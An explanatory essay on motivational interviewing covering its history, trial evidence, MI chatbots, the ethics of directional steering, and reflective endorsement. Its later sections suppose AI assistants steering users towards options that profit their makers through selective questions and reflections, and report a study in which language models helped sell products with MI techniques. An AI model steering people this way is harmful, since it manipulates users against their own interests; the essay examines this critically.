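Motivational interviewing (MI) helps people resolve ambivalence, such as Ruth's about cooking, by using their own reasons for change. Counsellors have used it since the 1980s, mostly with people who drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. By 2009, researchers had published more than 200 clinical trials of it.

### How the method began

Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009), trace the method to an unexpected result. The psychologist William Miller had trained nine counsellors to give behaviour therapy to problem drinkers, and three supervisors ranked the counsellors by how much empathy they showed. Those rankings accounted for two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later, far more than the choice of therapy did. Nine counsellors are too few for a precise estimate, but the rankings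 still accounted for a quarter of the variation after two years.

Miller then spent a sabbatical in Bergen, Norway, where young psychologists asked him to demonstrate how he would respond to their clients. They kept interrupting the role plays to ask why he had responded as he did. By answering, he put into words a method he had been using without realising it, and he published it in 1983. Six years later he met Stephen Rollnick, who told him the method had become popular in addiction treatment in the United Kingdom. They wrote the first book on it together in 1991.

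Addiction counsellors in the early 1980s often confronted their clients. Miller thought this was counterproductive, because a client who has to defend his drinking hears himself argue for it. He wanted clients to argue for change themselves, and he connected this idea to psychological theories that people's attitudes move towards what they hear themselves say.

### What an MI counsellor does

MI counsellors pay close attention to change talk, which is anything a client says in favour of changing, and sustain talk, which is anything she says in favour of staying the same. An ambivalent client produces plenty of both.

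*Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* (Frost, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) lists four overlapping processes in motivational interviewing. In engaging, the counsellor builds a working relationship with the client. In focusing, they settle on what to talk about. In evoking, the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change, and in planning, they work out how the client will go about it.

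Counsellors do most of this with a few conversational skills, which Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*. Counsellors ask open questions, which need more than a yes or no. They restate what the client said (simple reflections) or connect it to something else about her (complex reflections). They also recognise things she has done well (affirmations).

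Suppose Ruth talks to an MI counsellor about her dinners. The counsellor asks what her evenings are like, and Ruth says she gets home worn out at half past six. She mentions that she meant to cook more this year. The counsellor asks if she would like to talk about that, and she says yes.

The counsellor asks Ruth, "What would be good about cooking more?" Ruth says she feels like a proper adult on the nights she cooks, and that takeaway is costing her a fortune. Both remarks are change talk. Then she adds, "But by Thursday I can't face chopping an onion," which is sustain talk. A friend might suggest buying chopped onions, and Ruth would probably explain why that wouldn't help. The counsellor instead reflects both sides: "You're exhausted by Thursday, and you like how you feel when you've cooked." Ruth says Tuesdays aren't so bad. The counsellor offers an affirmation, pointing out that she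 has managed to cook twice in a fortnight while working full time, then asks what, if anything, she would like to do next. Ruth decides to buy the ingredients for one meal on Sunday and cook it on Tuesday.

### How it differs from advice and from neutral listening

The friend with the chopped onions is giving advice. According to *Behavior change* (2026), an overview of the field's theories, people whose ambivalence goes unrecognised tend to take well-meant advice as an attack on their freedom to choose. MI counsellors can still advise, but they ask permission first.

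In a 1993 experiment described by Miller and Rose, problem drinkers were randomly assigned to one of two styles of feedback on their drinking. In one, counsellors tried to persuade clients to change and confronted any resistance. In the other, motivational interviewing (MI), the same counsellors listened, reflected and drew out the clients' own concerns. Clients in the MI group produced about twice as much change talk (statements in favour of changing) and half as much resistance.

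In its usual, directional form, MI aims at a particular change, so the counsellor chooses questions and reflections that lead towards it, rather than following Ruth wherever she goes as a neutral listener would. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* shows how much these choices matter, using 66 sessions in which therapists talked to people with schizophrenia about taking their medication. When a therapist asked about not taking it, the patient replied with sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk only 8% of the time. After a question about both sides, 36% of replies were change talk and 19% were sustain talk.

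Such steering also affects inference, whether or not it becomes manipulation. If an assistant asks Ruth only what she enjoys about cooking, she will mostly give it reasons to cook. It can't count those reasons as evidence that she prefers cooking, because its questions produced the imbalance. Non-directional MI, which explores both sides evenly and aims only to help the person decide, should produce less one-sided evidence.

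### Effects on drinking and drug use

The most thorough review of MI for alcohol and drugs is *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers combined 93 randomised trials, 72 of them in the United States, with 22,776 participants in total. Participants had one to nine face-to-face sessions, most often one, and sessions lasted from 10 minutes to almost two and a half hours. The reviewers judged 69 of the trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

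Some trials count drinks and others count days of drug use, so the reviewers converted the results to a common scale, the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = difference between the groups' averages / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If it is 10 drinks a week, and people who had MI drink 2 fewer a week on average than the comparison group, the standardised mean difference is 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If outcomes in both groups follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 means that a random person from the MI group does better than a random person from the comparison group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if MI had no effect.

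In the table, positive numbers favour MI. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

| MI compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 (0.07 to 0.89) | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.28) | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.02) | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.17) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
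| Assessment with feedback | No data | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.40) | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.29) | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13) |

MI looks most effective when compared with no treatment, at least at first. The initial estimate of 0.48 is close to a medium effect, but it comes from only six trials with 471 people, and the effect soon shrinks. Usual treatment, which might consist of screening results, advice to stop and some leaflets, did slightly better than MI immediately after treatment and about as well in the long term.

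The most reliable benefit is over assessment with feedback, where people get reading material and can ask questions but have no counselling. The reviewers had moderate confidence in the medium- and long-term results for this comparison, and low or very low confidence in every other figure in the table. The long-term estimate for this comparison comes from only three trials with 448 people.

MI did no better than other active treatments at any point, but it could still be worth using if it takes less time. Miller and Rose describe Project MATCH, a trial with 1,726 clients in which four sessions of an MI-based therapy led to outcomes over three years similar to those from twelve sessions of either of two other treatments.

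MI is supposed to work by strengthening people's motivation, so the reviewers also looked at readiness to change and found no clear effect. The difference was 0.05 compared with no treatment (−0.11 to 0.22), 0.06 compared with usual treatment (−0.27 to 0.39) and 0.15 compared with another active treatment (0.00 to 0.30). None of the trials that compared MI with assessment and feedback measured readiness to change.

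These intervals are consistent with a small improvement, and the evidence is poor: the comparison with usual treatment included only two trials and 150 people. A questionnaire about readiness may also miss what changes in a good session. But if MI reduces drinking for a while without making people readier to change, the usual explanation of how it works is doubtful. People may drink less simply because someone spent an hour asking them about it.

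### Exercise, other habits and the quality of the trials

Evidence on other kinds of behaviour has similar weaknesses. Frost and colleagues examined 104 reviews of MI for adults and graded the evidence behind 155 statistical comparisons. They rated the evidence as low or very low quality for 128 of these, and found moderate-quality evidence of a benefit for 11. The benefits were small and mostly lasted less than six months. They included less binge drinking and more physical activity.

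*Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* (Zhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combined 97 trials with 27,811 participants. Programmes that included motivational interviewing increased total physical activity by 0.45 standard deviations. Daily step counts have a standard deviation of about 2,940, so this is equivalent to about 1,323 extra steps a day, which would be a worthwhile improvement for most people.

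However, many of these programmes included much more than MI, and many comparison groups received little or nothing. When Zhu and colleagues compared MI programmes only with others of similar intensity, they found no evidence that MI made a difference. The effect also faded, and there was no evidence of a benefit after a year. A programme with MI may therefore help people to exercise more, but so might any other programme that gave them as much attention.

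Later work has not changed this picture much. *Systematic and Meta-Analyses of Research on Motivational Interviewing* (2026), a bibliography for which Miller collects new entries, describes the findings of most meta-analyses as mixed, with small to medium effects on average. It includes Lundahl and colleagues' 2010 analysis of 119 studies, in which MI had an effect of 0.28 against weak comparison groups and a statistically insignificant effect of 0.09 against specific treatments.

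Many of these trials may not have tested MI properly, so poor delivery could be hiding a larger effect. According to the bibliography, trials often include little or no record of what the counsellors did, and Cochrane's reviewers ask future researchers to check that the counselling was MI. Researchers can't rely on counsellors to judge this themselves, since Miller and Rose report that clinicians' accounts of their own skill were unrelated to trained coders' ratings. But in a 2023 meta-analysis, Beck and colleagues found that brief counselling based on MI was not significantly more effective in studies that followed recommendations for ensuring proper delivery.

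### Does change talk lead to change?

Miller and Rose set out two explanations of how MI might work, both of which may be true. The technical explanation is that skilled counselling leads to more change talk and less sustain talk, which leads to a change in behaviour. The relational explanation is that the counsellor's empathy and collaborative attitude help people to change.

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, tested both explanations with data from 36 studies and 3,025 people. Coders listened to counselling sessions and classified what the counsellor and the client said. Open questions, reflections and affirmations counted as consistent with MI, while warnings, confrontation and unrequested advice did not. Most of the studies measured whether clients later reduced a risky behaviour such as heavy drinking, so a negative correlation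 with that behaviour is a good result.

| In the session | Correlated with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of MI-consistent counselling | Amount of change talk | .55 |
| Amount of MI-consistent counselling | Amount of sustain talk | .40 |
| Proportion of counselling consistent with MI | Proportion of change talk | .11 |
| Amount of change talk | Later risky behaviour | −.01 |
| Amount of sustain talk | Later risky behaviour | .19 |
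| Proportion of change talk | Later risky behaviour | −.16 |
| Counsellor's empathy | Later risky behaviour | −.04 |

The first two rows show that MI-consistent counselling was associated with more change talk and also with more sustain talk, which the theory did not predict. This may be partly because counsellors and clients both say more in longer sessions. But Magill and colleagues think the link with sustain talk is real, because clients who feel safe will talk about both sides of their ambivalence.

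The proportion of change talk predicted what people did later, but the amount did not. If Ruth makes 10 statements for cooking and 10 against, half of her statements are change talk. If she makes 30 of each, she produces three times as much change talk but is just as divided. If she makes 30 for and 10 against, the proportion rises to 75%, and on these results she is a little more likely to cook.

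The correlations that support the technical explanation are weak. If they were entirely causal, and counselling affected behaviour only through the proportion of change talk, the effect of counselling on behaviour would be .11 × .16, a correlation of about .02. The correlations may not be causal, since a client who was already going to cut down would probably talk more about cutting down.

The relational explanation had less support. Neither empathy nor the collaborative attitude that counsellors call "MI spirit" significantly predicted outcomes, whereas empathy had strongly predicted them among Miller's nine counsellors. Most counsellors in these studies scored well on both, so there may have been too few low scorers to reveal a difference.

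Clients' statements against change seem to be more informative than their statements for it. In the 1993 experiment, the more clients resisted during the session, the more they drank 6, 12 and 24 months later, but how much they spoke in favour of change did not predict their drinking. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* reports the same pattern among harmful drinkers in Goa, India, where less talk against change mattered more than extra talk in favour of it.

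Some kinds of change talk may also predict outcomes better than others. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein rated the strength of drug users' statements in recordings of MI sessions. Statements of desire, ability, reasons and need to change predicted how strongly clients committed themselves, but only the strength of their commitment directly predicted whether they stayed off drugs. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019) likewise concluded, in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, that the subtypes are not equally useful for predicting outcomes. By this reasoning, Ruth's "I'm making a curry on Tuesday" is a better guide to what she will have for dinner than her "I'd love to cook more."

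Even these modest links do not always appear. Hogan, Catley and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV*, studied 62 people whose pill bottles recorded every opening. When counselling was more MI-consistent, clients used more change talk and more sustain talk, but change talk made up a smaller share of the two. Nothing the counsellor or client said predicted whether the client became better at taking pills on time. On average, people took 76% of doses on time in the week before the session and 74% in the week after. The study was small and followed people for only a week after the session, and someone can miss a dose for reasons unrelated to motivation.

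### Chatbots that use the method

Training counsellors is slow and expensive, so several groups have built chatbots that use MI. A general-purpose chatbot may not do it well without help. mivision's *AI Not Ready to Coach Health Future* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4 departed from best practice when researchers at Flinders University in Australia tested it on simulated patients.

Ali and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o after clinicians helped them revise its instructions over many rounds. The early versions talked too much, made assumptions about how much people smoked and raised the subject of smoking before building rapport. Of the finished chatbot's statements, 98% were consistent with MI, compared with 92% in a collection of good demonstrations by human counsellors. GPT-4o also did the grading, though its judgements agreed reasonably well with those of four human coders.

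The researchers then paid 106 smokers to talk to the chatbot. On average, 59% of their statements about changing or not changing were change talk, compared with 53% in the human demonstrations. A week later, their confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their readiness to quit rose by 0.3, which was not statistically significant.

Ali and colleagues chose confidence as their main measure because earlier research had linked it to successful quitting, but it is only a predictor of quitting. The study also had no comparison group. The researchers had mostly selected smokers with low confidence, and people who score unusually low once tend to score higher the next time anyway. Some smokers may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

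*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (2025) compared two groups of adults in Hong Kong who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, 177 people in all. For five weeks, one group took an online course with an MI chatbot and the other followed links to government websites. Hesitancy, the main outcome, did not fall significantly in the chatbot group. That group's readiness to be vaccinated reached 4.5 out of 10 by the end of the course, compared with 3.1 in the other group, but by six months the scores were 3.6 and 3.4.

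The trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the course that came with it. The researchers also removed the "30% top outliers" from the data, which makes the results harder to interpret. They measured attitudes but not whether anyone got vaccinated. Of the 177 participants, 139 had already received three doses, in some cases because a government or employer required it.

*Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026) provides the best evidence that an MI chatbot can affect behaviour. Researchers at three Hong Kong clinics randomly assigned 627 people aged 45 to 75, who had or were at risk of high blood pressure or diabetes, to usual care or usual care plus 12 weeks with a chatbot. At the end, the chatbot group was doing 576 more MET-minutes of physical activity a week than the other group. MET-minutes are minutes of activity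 multiplied by its intensity relative to rest, so the difference equals 144 minutes of exercise that uses four times as much energy as resting. The chatbot group also ate about a quarter of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day. The effects were still present after nine months.

This is a more useful result than a rise in confidence, but it may overstate the benefit. The analysis covered only 460 of the 627 participants, and everyone knew which group they were in. People who used the chatbot as intended improved more, but that could be because the chatbot worked or because keen people both exercise more and finish programmes. The trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, also lists readiness to change as a main outcome, but the published abstract gives no result for it.

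Usual care is also a weak comparison, as it was in many of the exercise trials that Zhu and colleagues reviewed. To find out whether MI itself helped, researchers would need to compare the chatbot with one that gave ordinary advice for the same 12 weeks. It would also be better to count people's steps than to ask them how active they had been.

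## When does motivational interviewing become manipulation?

Suppose the counsellor who talked to Ruth about her dinners had decided beforehand that she ought to cook. The counsellor could get her to argue for a plan the counsellor had chosen by asking what would be good about cooking and reflecting her answers back. Counsellors have debated since the 1990s whether this is manipulation. Their arguments also apply to AI assistants, which can ask the same questions on behalf of companies that profit from one of the answers.

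### Changing someone who has not asked to change

Miller (1994), in *Motivational Interviewing*, observes that motivation problems typically arise when a therapist sees a need for change and the client does not. Therapists often call this denial, but Miller points out that the word covers very different things, including lying, ambivalence and not having noticed a problem.

A therapist's response can range from doing nothing to coercion. Miller thinks ethical concerns arise when the response doesn't seem to match the client's readiness to change. He places motivational interviewing between the extremes because the counsellor tries to bring out the client's own motivation by drawing attention to a conflict between a habit and something the client values more.

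Calling this "manipulative" both describes and condemns it, so Miller asks what the description might mean. It could mean that MI is effective at changing behaviour, but a good recipe book does that too. It could mean that MI changes people who have not asked to change, but a doctor who brings up a patient's smoking is also trying to do that. Or it could mean that MI works in ways the client may not notice. This is the most serious charge, because Ruth may not realise that her counsellor is choosing which of her remarks to repeat.

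Two psychologists replied the following year. Withers (1995), in *Motivational Interviewing*, asked whether MI raises any ethical issue that other therapies do not, and suggested judging a therapist's goals separately from the means of reaching them. A counsellor might hide half the considerations in pursuit of a good goal, such as Ruth's health, or use fair questions to sell her something she doesn't need. Seager (1995), in *Healing psychology's own motivational conflicts*, saw the dispute as a continuation of the long conflict between behaviourists and psychoanalysts, and proposed a motivational intervention to get the two sides talking.

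In *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited* (1995), Miller answered that a method is hard to judge apart from its goals and setting. He also hoped that a better understanding of how MI works would inform the debate. The main defence of MI depends on that understanding, which researchers still lack.

### Can MI work against a person's values?

Miller and Rollnick have long denied that MI is a trick. Their *Ten things that motivational interviewing is not* (2009) lists "a way of tricking people into doing what you want them to do" as one of the ten. They argue that if a change does not fit anything the client already wants or values, "there is no basis for MI to work". On this view, a counsellor who tried to talk Ruth into cooking would fail if she didn't care about it.

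*Would it be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent* (Black and Forsberg, 2014) considers whether hospital staff should use MI when they ask bereaved relatives to agree to organ donation. Black and Forsberg object to the defence because selectively reinforcing any statement might influence behaviour, whether or not the statement reflects a deeply held value. Suppose a son says that his mother was generous and that he can't bear the thought of surgery on her body. The counsellor asks him to say more about her generosity and lets the other remark pass. By the end he has given several reasons for donation and only one against. He agrees to it, but this doesn't show that he valued donation all along.

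Two psychological theories that Miller and Rose link to MI make this objection more plausible. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people adjust their attitudes to reduce a conflict with what they have said or done. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes partly from watching their own behaviour. Both processes can occur even if the person's first statement did not express a settled value.

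The defence also does little to protect ambivalent people, whom MI is meant to help. Ruth values being someone who cooks, but she also values the hour on the sofa that takeaway would give her. A counsellor could lead her to either choice without acting against her values, so the defence can be true even if the counsellor made the decision.

Supporters can point out that MI often fails even with skilled counsellors, as we would expect if it worked only on people who already had some motivation. But *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* (Black and Helgason, 2018) replies that the failures show only that some people were not manipulated. Others may still have been, just as an advertisement that most viewers ignore may mislead a few.

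Self-determination theory also supports the defence, because it holds that people keep up a change better when they feel they have chosen it. According to *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* (2012), practitioners who push patients to produce more change talk reduce the patients' autonomy and are likely to get worse results. This is some reassurance about drinking or exercise, where a person has to renew the decision every day, but less about organ donation or an expensive purchase, where the pressure has to work only once.

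Black and Forsberg noted that it is hard to tell whether MI has manipulated someone without knowing what she valued beforehand. A trial could record people's values weeks in advance, then randomly assign them to counselling that favours one option, the other, or neither. If people with similar values tended to choose whichever option their counsellor favoured, selective reinforcement would be the likely cause. Black and Forsberg accepted that they could not guarantee MI would never be manipulative, but they thought its use with relatives was permissible and proposed trials in countries where most people support donation.

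### Telling a family about a terminal illness

Black and Helgason apply these arguments to a dying patient who has not told her husband how ill she is. Such silence can do lasting harm. In a Swedish study of 691 men whose wives had died of cancer, those who were less prepared for the death had more anxiety, emotional numbness and trouble sleeping four to five years later. In many countries, staff are not allowed to tell the husband without the patient's consent. A counsellor could use directional MI to lead her towards telling him, or non-directional MI to help her decide whether to tell him.

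Pollak and colleagues argued that MI in palliative care must be non-directional, because there is no objectively correct answer about what makes a good death. Black and Helgason doubt that this is always true, but accept that the value of telling a husband depends on the patient's wishes and circumstances, such as whether the couple are estranged. The husband would benefit from knowing, but medical ethics normally puts the patient first. Supporters of directional MI can answer, as Miller and Rollnick do, that a patient who deep down does not want to tell him will not be persuaded to.

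Black and Helgason follow the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson in defining manipulation as intentional conduct that infringes a person's autonomy by "subverting and insulting their decision-making powers". Directional MI might do this by playing down good reasons against telling him, so that the patient decides without weighing them properly. Black and Helgason conclude that non-directional MI is ethically better, other things being equal.

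But Black and Helgason think non-directional MI may also be harder to do. Learning ordinary MI can take years, and Miller and Rollnick have conceded that staying neutral may take still more skill, because a counsellor can steer the patient by accident. Black and Helgason compare non-directional MI to walking a tightrope and directional MI to crossing a stream on stepping stones, where a slip means only wet feet. They therefore conclude that directional MI may be permissible overall, provided the counsellor is open about the aim and methods and the patient consents. They are not certain that consent would excuse any manipulation that did occur, but they are more confident that promising neutrality and then steering would itself violate the patient's autonomy.

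The argument from difficulty is weaker than it looks. A counsellor who tries to stay neutral and slips favours one side for a while, but a directional counsellor does so throughout the conversation. The best reply is that a patient can guard against a bias she knows about. If the counsellor says at the start, "I'd like to help you find a way to tell him," the patient can bring up the reasons not to. That is a good argument for openness, but a counsellor who aims for neutrality can be open too, by saying, "I'll try to be neutral, and I may not always manage it."

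The difficulty of staying neutral does not resolve the objection from Pollak and colleagues either. Black and Helgason responded to it by assuming that MI works only when a change fits the patient's values, but then accepted that this assumption may be false. If it is, a directional counsellor may be leading some patients to a disclosure that is bad for them.

The weak evidence for MI's mechanism does not justify directional MI. If selective reinforcement hardly affects what people do, it will seldom manipulate anyone, but it is also unlikely to lead a patient to tell her husband. If patients benefit mainly from an hour of someone's attention, an even-handed counsellor can provide that too. Black and Helgason's argument therefore supports openly directional MI where there is independent reason to think the outcome would be good for this particular patient, but not as the usual approach to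 conversations about death.

### Staying neutral in practice

*Research on MI in Equipoise* (Zuckoff and Dew, 2012) describes a neutral form of motivational interviewing. The clients had agreed to donate a kidney or part of their liver, usually to someone they knew, and had passed the medical and psychological checks. Over 95% of living donors say they would donate again, but 24% report significant psychological distress afterwards, and donors who still have doubts before surgery tend to do worse. Zuckoff and Dew wanted to resolve those doubts, but they thought any attempt to steer a donor towards or away from surgery would be unethical.

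The counsellor holds two telephone sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, and promises that neither the family nor the transplant team will hear what the donor says. They discuss how the donor came to the decision and the reasons for and against donating. If the donor wants to go ahead but has lingering fears, the counsellor uses ordinary MI to strengthen that commitment. If the donor has had a change of heart, the counsellor uses it to strengthen the decision not to donate. If the donor is truly undecided, the counsellor stays neutral and goes through the pros and cons.

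So the donor chooses the direction before the counsellor reinforces it. The method could still go wrong if the counsellor misjudged which way the donor was leaning, because the rest of the session would reinforce the wrong direction. Donors may also lean towards surgery because of family pressure, and Zuckoff and Dew mention estranged relatives who hope that donating will win them forgiveness. Confidentiality gives such donors at least one conversation in which they can back out without consequences.

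A randomised trial later compared this counselling with health education and with usual care. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *living donor outcomes improved by motivational interviewing*, donors who had MI had fewer symptoms of depression at six weeks, though not at three months. At three months they had less anxiety and fewer family problems related to the donation. These results are patchy, but they suggest people can benefit from MI when the counsellor has no preferred outcome.

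Neutrality has a drawback when one option is clearly better. Black and Helgason quote a later article in which Miller and Rose argue that exploring both sides equally with ambivalent clients would impede change. Few people would want a counsellor to be neutral about whether a patient with liver disease drinks.

*Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* (Resnicow, Delacroix and colleagues, 2022) calls the method "at its core persuasive", but distinguishes a directional conversation, which has a goal, from a directive one, in which the counsellor takes over the decision. Resnicow and colleagues accept a directional approach to a test that would clearly improve a patient's medical care, such as one for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer. They recommend neutrality where the benefit depends on the patient's own judgement. A test for Huntington's disease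 is one such case, because the result would not change treatment and people differ about whether they want to know. The same family history can call for different approaches, since learning of an inherited risk of breast cancer could greatly change a woman's screening but might barely affect a man's.

By this standard, Ruth's assistant should be neutral about her dinners. Nothing suggests that takeaway is harming her, and whether cooking is worth the effort depends on what she values.

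### When other people have an interest in the choice

In veterinary practice, the owner makes the changes and the animal gets most of the benefit. *From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026) examines how this affects the ethics of motivational interviewing. An owner who puts her dog on a diet has to resist its begging every day, and her reluctance may be a reasonable judgement about what she can manage. Gates and colleagues think the vet should acknowledge that burden openly and not treat her reluctance as an obstacle to overcome.

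Some people who refuse are not ambivalent. An owner may decline a treatment because she can't afford it, or refuse euthanasia because of her religion. A vet who responds by drawing out her reasons for saying yes has misunderstood her. Ruth's assistant could make the same mistake by exploring her motivation to cook when the problem is a broken oven.

The animal's interests can also justify overriding the owner. Gates and colleagues say that if the animal is clearly suffering, the vet may have to abandon motivational interviewing and act on a professional duty to the animal. They stress that motivational interviewing is not a way around informed consent. A vet who must insist on something should therefore say so, rather than guide the owner into seeming to choose it.

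Vets also have their own interests. Some earn more when they bring in more revenue, and some work for companies with sales targets. A conversation can feel collaborative while the vet steers it towards the profitable treatment, perhaps without realising. Even a two-sided reflection can introduce a bias. Ruth's counsellor reflected her tiredness first and her pleasure in having cooked last. Gates and colleagues warn that always using the same order may shift a client's attention without either person intending it. This would not be manipulation by Wilkinson's definition, because it is unintended, but an owner whom it nudged towards euthanasia could not reverse the decision.

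As a safeguard, they recommend that vets keep asking themselves whose interests they are serving, whether they are within their competence, and whether they are collaborating when they have a duty to be more direct. The questions are sensible, but vets may not answer them accurately, since practitioners tend to misjudge their own MI skills. Gates and colleagues cite a study of 134 practitioners in which even a year of monthly feedback did little to correct this. Removing the sales target would probably be more reliable than relying on vets to question themselves.

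Miller and Rollnick are stricter about commercial interests. After a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer to help it sell more, they responded in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI*, published in 2016 by MINT, their network of trainers. They wrote that nobody should ever use MI to sell products or to get people to do something that benefits the provider. Taken literally, this would stop a vet from using MI to recommend any treatment the practice charges for. They probably meant conversations held for the provider's gain, since they describe MI as a method for people whose main concern is the client's wellbeing.

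### Asking language models to sell with MI

Kong and Moon (2025), in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, tested whether language models would apply this rule. They asked five models to use motivational interviewing (MI) to sell five harmful products, such as cigarettes and alcohol, and five neutral ones, such as diamonds and books. Each model received three differently worded requests per product, or 30 in total, which produced 150 answers across the five models. Two researchers classified every answer, counting a refusal as ethical and any sales advice as unethical, even if it came with a warning. The models also took a 22-question test of their knowledge of MI.

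| Model | Knowledge test | Refused, neutral products | Refused, harmful products |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 77% | 0 of 15 | Most |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 77% | 0 of 15 | About half |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Every model helped sell every neutral product, usually without a warning. GPT-4o got nearly all the knowledge questions about motivational interviewing (MI) right, so ignorance of MI does not explain its answers. When it refused to help sell cigarettes, it usually said this would go against MI's purpose, but that reason applies equally to selling diamonds. The models seem to have responded more to the product's danger than to the misuse of MI.

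The models also did poorly when Kong and Moon asked them to classify the answers as ethical or unethical. Prompting them to first consider the purpose of MI and its ethical uses improved both their own answers and their classifications.

These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The standard is also debatable, since a bookseller who asks a customer what she enjoys reading is hardly manipulating her. More importantly, every request in the study openly proposed using MI to sell something. A company could ask for the same techniques without naming them, by telling its shopping assistant to ask open questions and reflect customers' enthusiasm. A model that refused only when a request included the words "motivational interviewing" would not protect those customers. Testing for this would require reading the assistant's conversations with customers and checking which of their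 remarks it followed up on.

### When steering is acceptable

These authors disagree about how much a counsellor may steer, but their conditions for doing so overlap.

Counsellors should disclose their aim. Black and Helgason require this of directional MI, and Gates and colleagues want vets to say when their own preference differs from the client's. If Ruth's assistant has a setting that encourages home cooking, it should tell her so before it asks what she likes about cooking. Disclosure also partly answers the worry that MI works in ways people do not notice, though knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it.

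The counsellor should have no stake in the outcome. Hardly anyone meets this condition perfectly, since hospitals want transplants and vets need to earn a living. Zuckoff and Dew addressed this by keeping the conversations secret from everyone who might want the organ. For an assistant whose maker earns a commission on takeaways, the equivalent would be to keep sales figures out of its training and instructions. Disclosing the commission would protect users less, because the assistant's questions would still favour takeaways.

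Where the right choice depends on the client's values, the counsellor should explore both sides evenly. An assistant that asks an equal number of questions about each side can still favour one by always finishing with it or remembering only the answers that support it. Resnicow and colleagues' exception for clear medical benefits is reasonable, but a company could apply it too broadly by deciding that whatever it sells is good for people.

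Finally, the client must be free to stop. Gates and colleagues think MI depends on people taking part voluntarily, and Zuckoff and Dew's counsellors help donors withdraw if they want to. A counselling session ends, whereas an assistant on Ruth's phone could bring up her cooking every evening. If she says she doesn't want to talk about it, the assistant should drop the subject until she raises it.

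## What does it take to endorse a preference on reflection?

Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant lets it order only dinners she would endorse. The company could interpret that rule in three ways. Actual endorsement requires that Ruth has thought about the matter and agreed. Predicted endorsement requires only that she would agree if someone asked her now. Idealised endorsement requires that she would agree if she were better informed and thinking more clearly.

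### Wanting to want something

The usual starting point for actual endorsement is a 1971 article by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt about what makes someone a person. Course notes from Pomona College set out its definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a curry. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to move you to act. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but not want it to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in favour of it.

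Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug, wants not to act on the craving, and takes the drug against his will. A "wanton" has no view about which of his desires he should act on. Ruth wants a curry and also wants to cook. If she wants to follow her desire to cook on Thursdays, ordering her a curry that day would serve the desire she has sided against. If she has never cared which desire she follows, she is a wanton in this choice and has endorsed neither.

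In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt argues that a desire does not by itself give a person a reason to act. It gives him "a problem", which is whether to accept the desire as his own or disown it. People often accept a desire without noticing or "in weary resignation", and for Frankfurt it does not matter how they came to have it. His standard is therefore weaker than reflective endorsement, which requires informed thought and freedom from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) raises the worry that someone could brainwash a person into endorsing a motive.

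The word "endorse" is also ambiguous. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories of autonomy need to separate two forms of endorsement, and begins with people who deliberately eat a Twinkie. Ruth might similarly think that tiredness is a good reason to order in tonight and still dislike being someone who orders in. Her answer will depend on which of these the assistant asks about.

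Gary Watson objected in 1975 that Frankfurt's account had no good place to stop adding higher-order desires. Ruth wants her wish to cook to win, but she suspects that the wish is really her mother's. If she needs a third-order desire to settle that, she may need a fourth to settle the third. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces Frankfurt's replies. Frankfurt first appealed to a "decisive commitment", which Watson called arbitrary. He then compared reflection to checking a sum. Someone could go on checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary if she has found no conflict and expects none. In 1992 he proposed that people endorse a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning they have no inclination to change how things stand. Peeters objects that this is too passive to fit Frankfurt's own picture of a person.

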